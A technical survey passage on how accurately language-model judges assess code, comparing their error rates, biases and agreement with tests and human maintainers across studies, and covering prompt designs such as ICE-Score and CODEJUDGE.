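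Swapping the order of the two programs changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. Claude-3.7-Sonnet tended to pick whichever program came second, and Gemini-2.5-Pro was the least sensitive to order. The averages in the table don't show this, because a judge that always picked the second program would score exactly 50%.

Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the code. When the judges saw only the code, Gemini-2.5-Pro chose correctly in 90% of pairs written by Claude-3.7-Sonnet, 83% of those by Gemini-2.5-Flash and 73% of its own. The 12 judges in this part of the study averaged 79%, 69% and 62% on the same three groups, so Gemini-2.5-Pro probably has no special difficulty with its own code. Jiang and colleagues suspect that coding style or formatting affects the verdicts. Another possible explanation is that a stronger model's mistakes are harder to detect.

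Pointwise marks can be more informative than their frequent ties suggest. Qwen3-14B gave the right program the higher mark in 46% of pairs and the wrong program the higher mark in 8%, so it was right in 86% of the pairs it did not tie. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a similar share of ties but gave the higher mark to the wrong program more often (31% of pairs) than to the right one (21%), so a search that followed its marks would tend to discard correct programs.

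### Choosing from a pool

Every pair in CodeJudgeBench contains exactly one right program, but the pool in a real search may contain several or none. Jiang and colleagues came closer to this with sets of five solutions to the same problem. A judge succeeded only if it preferred a right solution to all the wrong ones. Gemini-2.5-Pro succeeded in 42% of cases when judging its own solutions and 82% when judging Claude-3.7-Sonnet's.

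A search could return a right program in more than 42% of cases. A judge fails this test if it ever prefers a wrong program to a right one, but a knockout tournament could still end with a right program after such a mistake. Four of the five solutions were right for 158 of the 256 problems in the Gemini set, so even a random pick would return a right one for roughly 63% of the problems.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) measured how often the patch a judge chooses passes the tests, using the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 each wrote one patch per issue, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among the three. On average, 76.1% of the patches passed. A perfect judge would have chosen a passing patch for 84.4% of the issues, because the rest had none. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose one for 78.2%. That was about a quarter of the possible gain over the average,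 and 1.4 points better than always taking the patch from Claude Opus 4.5.

A judge can have high overall accuracy and still be little help with selection. For example, a search might produce ten programs for each of two problems, with nine correct for the easy problem and one correct for the hard problem. A judge that passes every program for the easy problem and fails every program for the hard one is right about 18 of the 20, or 90%. But the search can't use its verdicts to choose between programs for the same problem.

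In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tested six ways of predicting whether a program is correct without running it, using the open models Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. One was the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the program is correct. Others used the model's internal activations. Predictors trained on one benchmark often worked on another, but largely because they detected problems on which the model tends to fail. They had limited ability to rank the candidates for a single problem, which best-of-n requires.

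### Passing or failing a single program

A loop that accepts or rejects one program at a time needs a different measurement, because the judge has no second program to compare it with. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, asked eight models to judge 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions. The problems came from CoderEval, a benchmark built from open-source projects, and many of the functions depend on other code in their project. Crupi and colleagues first removed problems with unreliable tests, including nine whose tests an empty function could pass.

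The table gives each judge's kappa, its agreement with the tests beyond chance. The judges reasoned step by step before answering.

| Judge | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.16 | 0.09 |
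| GPT-4-turbo | 0.21 | 0.10 |

DeepSeek Coder 1.3B accepted 82% of the correct Java functions and 79% of the incorrect ones, so it barely distinguished between them. GPT-4-turbo, the best of the eight models, accepted 50% of the incorrect Java functions and rejected 28% of the correct ones. It was stricter in Python, where it accepted 35% of the incorrect functions but rejected 54% of the correct ones. All eight models are now several generations old.

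Crupi and colleagues read a sample of the mistakes. Of the false acceptances, 37% were bugs that the judge missed, such as the absence of a check for null values that the description required. Another 32% came from missing context, where nothing in the judge's input showed that the function needed another part of the project. However, the judges did no better overall on functions without outside dependencies. The description was ambiguous in 27% of the false acceptances. The most common cause of false rejections (33%) was invention, where the judge rejected a function for statements that weren't in it or for lacking something it contained.

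In a follow-up, *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) tested a newer judge, GPT-4.1-mini, on 5,641 Java programs, about 30% of which were correct. It passed 23% of the wrong programs and failed 16% of the right ones, for a kappa of 0.54. The improvement over GPT-4-turbo reflects easier material as well as a better model, since three-quarters of the problems came from collections of short exercises.

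The follow-up also trained small models on 19,484 programs labelled by tests. Training raised the kappa of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B from 0.35 to 0.57, slightly above GPT-4.1-mini. It cut the false acceptance rate of Llama-3.2-3B from 48% to 8% but increased false rejections. The trained judges still made many mistakes, but for four of five small generators, producing several programs and having these judges choose among them gave better results than one attempt by a much larger model from the same family.

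The probability a trained judge assigned to its own verdict was also a useful guide to whether the verdict was right. When Llama-3.2-3B's verdicts counted only if that probability was at least 0.9, more than 80% of the programs it passed were correct. This threshold left a quarter of the programs without a verdict.

### Small faults and log-probabilities

Suppose that someone changes `values[n // 2]` in the median function to `values[n // 3]`. The program still looks like a median function, and a judge may pass it. But a language model can also assess code without giving a verdict, through the probability that it would have written that code itself:

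log P(x | g) = Σᵢ log P(tokenᵢ | g, earlier tokens).

If the model gives the token `2` a probability of 0.9 at that point and `3` a probability of 0.01, changing `2` to `3` lowers the total log probability by ln(0.9/0.01), or 4.5, at that token alone. Comparing the two programs' totals would show which one contains the fault.

*Semantic vs. Structural Signals* (Fedrushkov, He and colleagues, 2026) compared log-probability with explicit judging on HumanEval-X, a set of programming exercises. The explicit judges, especially the larger ones, performed strongly on programs that models had written, but they failed to distinguish correct solutions from copies with one minimal change. Log-probability consistently separated those pairs but did worse on the model-written programs.

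A likely reason for its weakness is that a model's mistakes consist of tokens that a model considered probable, which need not be true of artificial faults. Campos and colleagues cite earlier work with a similar result, in which token probabilities barely separated failing programs from passing ones.

The 2025 experiment by Crupi and colleagues seems to contradict the finding about explicit judges, but some of the judges' apparent skill at finding bugs was a tendency to reject altered code. The experiment started with 332 correct functions that both GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo had passed, and used a tool to put a small bug in each. The two judges then rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions. But they also rejected many versions with harmless changes, such as a renamed variable or a `for` loop rewritten as a `while` loop. GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of these in Java and 36% in Python, and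 GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about half.

This matters late in a search, when the candidates often differ by only a line or two. Log-probability may not solve the problem, because a model writes the changes, not a tool that inserts faults at random.

### Judges tested in 2026

The most detailed measurement of recent judges is in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026). Li gave judges patches that 35 coding agents had written for 250 issues in SWE-bench Verified, along with the issue and the project's name. The judges couldn't open the rest of the project or run anything. The table shows the median error rates across the 35 agents.

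| Judge | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |

These false acceptance rates are no better than GPT-4-turbo's on CoderEval, except for GPT-6 Sol on Java, but the tasks are much harder and much stronger agents wrote the patches. The second difference turned out to be important. GPT-6 Sol passed 2% of the wrong patches from one agent and 69% of those from another. On the same issues, all three judges tended to pass a larger share of the wrong patches from agents that solved more issues overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.82 between that share and the number of issues solved. The same pattern appeared in eight agents built on different software. A judge that works well on today's generator may therefore pass a larger share of wrong programs after an upgrade to a better generator.

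Judges also accepted wrong patches more often on difficult issues. Li estimates that GPT-6 Sol was 39 percentage points less likely to pass a wrong patch if every other agent had solved the issue than if none had. The estimated difference was 48 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 38 for GPT-5 mini.

Even with more to read, a judge still has to predict what code will do. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had the whole project, the tests and a correct reference patch, but couldn't execute anything. One of its main sources of error was assuming how a function behaves without tracing through its code.

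Recent judges do very well on some narrower tasks. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) tested them on refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing its behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview detected 225 of 226 faulty refactorings, but 185 of those were compilation errors, which a compiler would report using very little compute. More impressively, the model caught 40 of the 41 faults that changed the program's behaviour. These figures cover only faulty refactorings, so they don't measure how many sound ones the model would reject. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found high rates of false rejection on short functions.

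### Judges that write tests

A judge can also write tests from the goal, have a computer run them, and score a program by the share it passes. The judge then doesn't have to predict what the code does, but it must still work out the correct output for each input. If it gets an output wrong, or requires something the goal doesn't specify, such as returning 0 for the median of an empty list, the test rejects correct programs. The test-case pairs in CodeJudgeBench measure a related skill and were the hardest part of the benchmark overall.

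*SWEPatchTest* (2026) measured false acceptance and false rejection on 619 software tasks, using tests written by coding agents and patches from various other runs. The configuration best at rejecting wrong patches rejected 88.6% of them but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones.

*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) reports even more false rejections on a sample of 30 tasks. A model's first tests rejected 81% of the correct patches by GPT-5.5 and 68% of those by a second model, often because the tests required details of one solution. Revising the tests lowered these rates to 49% and 34%, but false acceptances rose by 17.5 and 16.2 points, which offset about half of the gain. GPT-6 Astra decided which patches were correct, so the figures depend on another model's judgement.

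It isn't clear that a model judges code better by writing tests than by reading the code. *Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge* (ICLR workshop, 2026) found that both methods do poorly on harder problems and that combining them consistently works better than using either alone. It also found that a model writes more accurate and varied tests when it writes them in sequence instead of independently. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) found that a model's verdicts were about as good as a structured test suite, and better than a minimal one, for choosing programs for training data. That result may not carry over to a search that returns a single program, because training data can still be useful if some of its programs are wrong.

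### How far to trust an acceptance

A user of a search loop wants to know how likely an accepted program is to be right. As the invented counts for 200 programs showed, this depends on how many of the candidates were right to begin with as well as on the judge's error rates. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, t the share of correct candidates that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. Correct programs that pass make up pt of all candidates, and wrong programs that pass make up (1 − p)f. So

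P(correct | accepted) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

A judge with t = 0.8 and f = 0.1 would be better than most of those above. If half the candidates are correct, 89% of the programs it accepts would be correct, but this falls to 47% if only a tenth of the candidates are correct.

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. An acceptance multiplies the odds that a program is correct by t/f, which is 8 for this judge. Odds of 1 to 1 become 8 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9. Here is the same calculation with measured error rates:

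| Judge and material | t | f | t/f | Correct if accepted, p = 0.5 | Correct if accepted, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, CoderEval Java | 0.72 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 59% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Java functions | 0.84 | 0.23 | 3.7 | 79% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, SWE-bench patches | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.4 | 58% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Sol, SWE-bench patches | 0.78 | 0.40 | 1.9 | 66% | 18% |
| Strictest agent-written tests, SWEPatchTest | 0.50 | 0.11 | 4.4 | 81% | 33% |

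The rows show how much false acceptance matters, but they can't be used to rank the judges because they come from different programs. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepts 90% of correct patches, but its approval hardly changes the odds that a patch is correct because it also accepts most of the wrong ones. The agent-written tests reject half of the correct patches, but passing them is much stronger evidence that a patch is correct. If only a tenth of the candidates are correct and t is 0.8, f would have to be about 1% for 90% of the accepted programs to be correct.

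A loop could generate independent candidates and stop at the first one the judge accepts. With p = 0.1, t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the judge accepts 17% of candidates, so the loop takes about six attempts on average. Raising the limit from 5 attempts to 20 increases the chance that the loop accepts a program from 61% to 98%, but an accepted program still has a 47% chance of being correct, regardless of which attempt produced it.

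The loop can also stop and return a program when the generator cannot solve the problem. Every acceptance is then false, and the chance of at least one in k attempts is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. With f = 0.1, this chance reaches 88% after 20 attempts. With GPT-6 Sol's median rate of 0.4, it reaches 92% after five. Li's results suggest that the problem could be worse in practice, because f was highest on the issues that few agents solved, where p is also low.

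When a loop such as Anthropic's Outcomes revises a program in response to criticism, the candidates aren't independent. Good criticism raises p from one version to the next. But the revisions fix only the faults the judge detects, so a program that is still wrong after several rounds is more likely to pass the same judge than a new wrong program.

Running any available tests before calling the judge raises p. If a tenth of the candidates are correct and the tests remove 80% of the wrong ones, 36% of the remaining candidates are correct. About 82% of the programs accepted by the judge with t = 0.8 and f = 0.1 would then be correct, up from 47% without the tests. That assumes the judge detects the faults the tests missed as well as it detects other faults. If the missed faults are subtler and f doubles to 0.2, the figure is 69%.

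## How often does the judge agree with human reviewers?

Tests check what a program does when it runs. Human reviewers also consider whether the code is readable, fits the rest of the project and solves the reported problem, so their ratings can reveal faults that tests miss. Judges match those ratings closely on some tasks and hardly at all on others. Reviewers also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any judge can match them.

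### Ratings of translated, generated and summarised code

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, measured agreement on three tasks: translating a program into another programming language, writing a function from a description, and summarising code. They took 50 problems for each task and collected three answers to each problem from 12 small and medium-sized models. Two people who knew the programming languages rated all 450 answers from 1 to 5, and the average of their ratings was the reference label.

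In the simplest judging method, a model gives each answer one score. G-Eval has the model write out evaluation steps and then averages 20 sampled scores. BatchEval has the model score ten answers together, over five rounds. Wang and colleagues also tested models trained as judges and older formulas that measure how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer. The table gives each method's Pearson correlation with the human ratings.

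| Method | Translation | Generation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one score | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o with G-Eval | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o with BatchEval | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5, one score | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Prometheus 2, trained for judging | 0.39 | 0.40 | −0.17 |
| Best text-overlap formula | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| The two human raters with each other | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

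On the paper's scale of 100, the best judge scored 81.32 for translation and 68.51 for generation, which Wang and colleagues call near-human. The comparison flatters the judges slightly, because an average of two ratings contains less noise than one rating. If both raters' marks have the same spread, a judge's typical correlation with a single rater is

r(judge, one rater) = r(judge, average) × √((1 + r(rater, rater)) / 2).

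The judge's agreement with human reviewers is 0.78 for translation and 0.65 for generation, compared with 0.86 and 0.80 between the two reviewers. For generation, the judge's result is noticeably below human agreement and barely better than text overlap.

Wang and colleagues attribute the differences between tasks to what each task involves. A model often translates a program almost line by line, while the reference translation may do the same job differently. Text overlap is therefore a poor measure of translation quality, but a judge that can read both languages doesn't need a reference. The code generation problems depend mainly on calling a project's own functions correctly. The judges had a limited understanding of those functions, but comparing the code with the reference answer shows whether it calls the right ones.

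For summaries, the judge and the raters seem to have interpreted the task differently. The raters wanted a short statement of what the code does, but many answers went through it step by step. GPT-4o gave one of these long summaries 5 out of 5, while its two human raters gave it 2.75 on average.

These judges date from 2024. A newer study, *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026), used 18 judges, each counting one kind of problem in revised patches. Their counts correlated at 0.40 to 0.68 with the average count of two researchers. Agreement still varies a great deal with what the judge has to assess, but the task is different, so this isn't evidence that judges have failed to improve.

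### How close counts as agreement

Researchers can also count how often a judge and a person give the same mark. On a ten-point scale, they must first decide how close two marks must be to count as the same. In *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, Sivapiran and Uddin (2026) tried three tolerances in a pilot study on 200 problems. One person and three model judges rated qualities such as readability and coding style. The table gives kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

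| Judge | Within 3 points | Within 2 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Claude-3-haiku | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

With a tolerance of three points, a mark of 5 agrees with any mark from 2 to 8. Two people who chose marks from 1 to 10 at random would agree 58% of the time. The three judges look similar at this tolerance, but with a tolerance of one point, Claude-3-haiku's kappa is a third lower than GPT-3.5-turbo's. All three models are old. The pilot also had only one human rater, so disagreements could reflect either the judges' errors or that person's taste.

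Even if scores within one point of each other count as agreement, a reviewer and the judge can agree on every score and still prefer different programs. In the run on the median function, the search kept the second revision because the judge gave it 9 and the previous version 8. A reviewer who gave the revision 8 and the previous version 9 would be within one point of the judge on both programs, but would have kept the previous version.

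### High correlation and poor ranking

The same problem affects correlation. Suppose that reviewers' marks for a large pool of programs have a standard deviation of σ, and that the judge's score is the reviewers' mark plus an unrelated error with a standard deviation of s. The correlation between them is

r = σ / √(σ² + s²).

If σ is 2 points, a correlation of 0.81 means that s is about 1.45. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the judge correctly orders two programs whose reviewer marks differ by d points is Φ(d / (s√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 97% for a difference of four points but only 60% for half a point.

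Late in a search, most of the weak candidates are gone. If the remaining marks have a standard deviation of 0.5, the same judge with the same errors has a correlation of only 0.33. Scores that were good enough to remove the bad programs are then a poor guide to choosing among the good ones.

The answers that Wang and colleagues used probably varied widely in quality, since they came from models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters. Comparing two answers to the same problem was harder than scoring a single answer. The judge could pick either answer or declare a tie, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. For translation, GPT-4o was right in 57% of comparisons, and BatchEval raised this to 65%. For generation, no method exceeded 55%. The narrower range of quality may not be the only reason for the weaker results, because the prompts also differed from those for single scores.

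*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on choices that developers had made between two models' outputs. The developers were completing code in an editor, asking for an edit to existing code, or asking a programming question in a chat. The two outputs were often similar, with a median difference of five lines for completions and nine for edits, though it was 123 for chat answers.

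Mittal and colleagues showed each judge every pair in both orders and measured accuracy on the pairs where its choice stayed the same. Guessing would give 50%. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best judge for completions, matching the developer's choice in 68% of these cases. Atla Selene 1 was best for chat, at 67%, and Skywork Critic was best for edits, at 56%. These last two models were trained specifically to judge.

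These figures leave out many inconsistent or unusable verdicts. If those count as errors, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on completions falls to 56%, and Atla Selene 1's accuracy on chat falls to 24%.

Mittal and colleagues then compared what developers and judges value. They had a model identify the better option in each pair on criteria such as clarity and error handling, and fitted separate statistical models to the developers' choices and to each judge's. For completions, the judges gave more weight than developers to whether the code's logic fits the task, and less to clarity. In chat, judges tended to choose longer explanations and developers shorter ones.

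In one example, a developer chose between two completions that counted how many previous days had a stock price no higher than today's. The developer chose the one that set the first day's value explicitly before the loop. Five of the eight judges with a consistent verdict chose the other, more minimal version. Neither choice is clearly a mistake, but a search guided by those five judges would have moved away from what this developer wanted.

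### How much reviewers agree with each other

A single developer's choice is also an imperfect label. When several other people reviewed 30 of the pairs in each setting, their majority matched the developer's choice for 83% of completions, 70% of chat answers and 67% of edits. These percentages are rough because the samples are small, but they suggest that the best judges had little room to improve in chat, at least on the pairs where those judges were consistent, and much more in completions.

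Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, studied disagreement over bug fixes at Google. Three of the researchers judged whether 52 patches for five bugs were valid fixes. Every patch made a previously failing test pass. Each rater read the bug report and a correct fix, wrote a rubric and applied it. Their agreement was low, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.31.

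The raters disagreed about what caused a bug and whether a patch could include unnecessary changes, and they sometimes misunderstood the code. When each rater reassessed the patches with a colleague's rubric, many verdicts changed, and kappa between a rater's two sets of verdicts was only 0.35 to 0.49. Three new raters who shared jointly written rubrics reached a kappa of 0.66. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about what a good patch should do, which no judge can settle by reading the code more carefully.

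Shi and colleagues next gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a rubric for each of 48 bugs and asked it to assess 115 patches. Its kappa with the human verdicts was 0.75 on the 70% of patches where three raters had agreed from the start, and 0.57 on all 115. Of all the patches the judge accepted, the raters finally decided that about 35% were invalid.

Leaving out disputed cases can therefore make a judge look much better than it would be in use. A judge may also do worse in a search than either figure suggests, because these rubrics drew on a correct fix, which a search would not have.

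### Maintainers' decisions and test results

METR's study of March 2026 compared test results with the decisions of people who maintain the software. Four maintainers of established Python projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed.

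The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They approved 68% of the human patches that had previously been merged. METR treated this as the highest rate a model could be expected to reach, and divided each model's merge rate by 0.68.

Suppose a model's patches pass the tests on 60% of issues and maintainers would merge its patches on 25%. The adjusted merge rate is 25% / 0.68, or 37%, so the gap between tests and maintainers shrinks from 35 points to 23. In METR's real data, the average gap was 35 points before the adjustment and 24 after. The adjustment assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they do accept some bad ones, the true gap is larger.

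Reviewers rejected patches mainly because the fix was faulty, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality, such as being verbose. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but reviewers rejected many of the additional passing patches for code quality, so its merge rate was barely higher. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

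Tests that reject good work seem to be rare on this benchmark. The 31 failed patches covered 27 issues, and the maintainers would have accepted a failed patch for only one of those issues.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, because each model had only one attempt and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The review conditions were also unusual. The maintainers could not run the projects' automated checks, although they knew the patches had passed a set of tests. Many issues were old, and a maintainer might have recognised a human patch. The study covers only part of one benchmark, with one agent setup.

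A judge that perfectly reproduced the projects' original merge decisions would have passed all 47 human patches. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so a test against their decisions would have marked that judge wrong on about a third.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro found more errors on the strict side. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated these tasks by reading the project's files and running its tests, and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 as broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and 249 were broken according to their labels.

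The engineers found that too little test coverage was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agent review put the figure at 4.1%. Most of the other broken tasks had a mismatch between the tests and the description. The audit found tests that required unmentioned details, and descriptions that left out behaviour a developer could not reasonably infer or that pointed towards the wrong behaviour. These mismatches arise because developers write tests to check one specific change, often after long discussions that don't appear in the task description.

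The best models' pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed 80.3% of them passed at least a third of the broken ones. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark.

### Predicting what maintainers merge

*MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) compared judges directly with maintainers' decisions. Mathlib is a large library of mathematics written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every proof. Contributors submit changes as pull requests, which maintainers review before merging. A proof that passes the check can still be too specialised, badly named or hard to reuse, so maintainers mostly review for quality and fit.

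The benchmark contains 15,895 versions of pull requests, all of which had passed Mathlib's build checks. Xie and colleagues labelled a version "merge-ready" if Mathlib accepted it, and "not merge-ready" if the contributor revised it before acceptance or the project never merged it. The judges could not see reviewers' comments.

The most reliable judge was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4. It could read the whole library and had Mathlib's style guidance, automated diagnostics and the contributor's description of the change. On a balanced sample of 1,000 versions, it rated 92% of the accepted ones merge-ready, but also about 83% of the others. It correctly rejected only 12% of the others and gave no usable verdict on the remaining 5% or so. Its approval therefore multiplies the odds that a version is acceptable by only 0.92/0.83, or about 1.1.

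Codex's numerical scores were slightly more useful than its verdicts. In a randomly chosen pair of one accepted version and one that was not accepted, the accepted version had the higher score about 61% of the time. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 66%, but it returned a valid review for only 56% of the versions, partly because many runs exceeded the time limit. Adding the diagnostics and the contributor's description did not improve how either agent ranked the versions.

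Xie and colleagues also paired an early version of a pull request with the final version that Mathlib accepted. A search faces a similar choice when it decides whether to keep a revision. They ran this test only on open models without access to the library, and counted a tie as half right. When given the most information, a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Qwen scored 51% and Qwen3-8B scored 49%, so neither did better than guessing.

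The labels are probably harsher than a reviewer's judgment would be, because an early version may have needed only a trivial correction. Some contributors also abandon pull requests for reasons unrelated to the code, but removing the versions that Mathlib never merged changed the main results by less than a percentage point. No Mathlib experts attempted the same task, so it isn't clear how well a person would do with the same information.

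No comparable study seems to exist for ordinary software, and merge decisions may be worse labels there. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that facts about the submitter were the strongest predictors of whether a project merged a pull request. The same user submitted and merged the change in 58% of merged human pull requests and 78% of merged AI-written ones. A judge trained to predict such decisions could learn more about who submits code than about its quality.

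### What a judge can add to tests

A judge is most useful where two programs behave identically but a maintainer would accept only one. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, give an example from a benchmark built by the AI company Cognition. The task was to create a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning in a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning, then printed the remaining lines directly to the error stream, as in this simplified version:

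```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

The output is correct today. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the message will be split between two places. The maintainer's rubric requires the whole message to go through the function, and a patch that breaks this rule fails.

FrontierCode uses tests and other automated checks to assess behaviour, and a language model to judge qualities such as readability and adherence to a project's conventions. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote the criteria and decided which ones a patch must meet to be merged. The judge therefore answers a narrow question for each criterion. Lu and colleagues give no figure for how often the model's answers match the maintainers', so the benchmark shows how to combine a judge with tests but not how accurate the judge is.

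Judges can also find functional faults that the tests miss. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) examined reviews by Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models, including 27 rejections of patches that the study had labelled correct. In 18 of these, the reviewer pointed to a real defect that the project's official fix also contained. Five more described a real defect outside the scope of the issue, and only one described a defect that does not occur. All 27 count as false rejections under the study's labels, although most contain information a developer could use.

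The written review can also be better than the verdict when the judge accepts a wrong patch. Claude Haiku, at high reasoning effort, accepted 28 wrong patches but named the defect in 16 of those reviews. A loop that reads only the verdict would keep these 16 patches, but the generator could still fix them if the loop passed it the criticism.

Neither use of a judge replaces simple automated checks. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) checked a judge against people's labels in 292 cases of attempts to combine two conflicting versions of a program. The judge accepted no attempts that people had labelled bad, but it rejected 35% of those labelled good. However, it had accepted four of five attempts that failed an automated check of syntax and structure.

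## Which ways of asking make the judge more accurate?

A judge's error rates depend on the prompt as well as the model. On one set of 164 correct functions, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26% when it only had to answer yes or no, and 73% when it also had to explain and fix any fault. Other prompts have the judge analyze the code before giving a verdict, list errors, or make several separate assessments. Asking for the analysis first has the most support, but much of the evidence comes from models now several generations old.

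### A score from 0 to 4

Zhuo (2023), in *ICE-Score*, introduced an early prompt designed specifically for judging code. It names one quality to rate, either usefulness or functional correctness, and gives criteria for it. A shortened version for the median function might be:

```
Rate the code on functional correctness only.
1. Read the problem and identify what the code must do.
2. Check whether the code does all of it.
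3. Give a score from 0 (lowest) to 4 (highest).
Problem: Return the median of a list without changing the list.
Code: (the source code of the function)
```

The steps in ICE-Score's prompt describe an analysis, but the model can give the score without writing anything for steps 1 and 2. ICE-Score calls the model once, at a temperature of zero, while G-Eval, the method it builds on, averages many sampled scores.

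Zhuo tested ICE-Score with GPT-3.5 as the judge, comparing its scores with developers' ratings of short Python programs from CoNaLa, a set of 472 questions from a programming forum. Zhuo measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which in its simplest form is the share of pairs that the judge and the developers put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Within each problem, ICE-Score's tau was 0.56, against 0.51 for the best earlier formula. For agreement with test results on exercises in four programming languages, the figures were 0.34 and 0.25. When Zhuo pooled programs from different exercises, ICE-Score and a text-overlap formula both had a tau of 0.31, although the formula had a correct solution for comparison and ICE-Score did not.

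GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so these figures matter mainly as the baseline that later prompts tried to beat.

### Analysis before the verdict

*CODEJUDGE* (Tong and Zhang, 2024) splits the request into two calls. In the first, the model identifies the requirements, works through the code and reports any requirement that the code does not meet. The prompt includes an instruction not to write a corrected version. In the second, the model receives only this analysis and answers yes if the code is correct according to the analysis, and no otherwise.

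The table shows how often GPT-3.5's verdicts matched the tests. The figures in brackets are for prompts that also included a correct solution. For ICE-Score, a 4 counts as a pass and anything lower as a fail.

| Prompt | Introductory exercises | Competition problems | Tasks that use code libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no only | 65% (76%) | 40% (53%) | 42% (66%) |
| ICE-Score | 62% (71%) | 52% (60%) | 46% (67%) |
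| Analysis, then verdict | 73% (81%) | 57% (68%) | 55% (75%) |

When the judge was not given a correct solution, the written analysis raised its accuracy by 8 to 17 points over the bare question. But 57% accuracy is still poor for a choice between two answers, and the verdicts on competition problems correlated only 0.15 with the test results.

The gain was also smaller with a stronger judge. With Llama-3-70B, accuracy on the introductory exercises rose from 77.4% to 81.7%. A current model may gain even less, especially if it already reasons at length before it answers.

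On two of the three sets, a correct solution helped GPT-3.5 more than the analysis did. On the library tasks, adding a correct solution to the bare question raised accuracy by 24 points, compared with 13 for the analysis. Most searches have no correct solution to supply, but a search for a faster version of a working program can use the existing program as the reference.

Tong and Zhang inspected 600 of the wrong verdicts. In 53% of them, the model had misunderstood the code's logic, and in 26% it had misidentified the requirements. In the remaining 21%, it demanded often unnecessary error handling, such as checks for invalid input.

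### Errors weighted by severity

Tong and Zhang also designed a prompt that leads to a graded score. It gives the model a list of error types and asks which of them the program contains. A missing import is negligible, an unhandled edge case is small, a logic error is major, and an undefined function or unfinished code is fatal. Conventional code then calculates

score = 1 − min(100, 5 × small + 50 × major + 100 × fatal) / 100,

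where each word stands for the number of errors of that severity.

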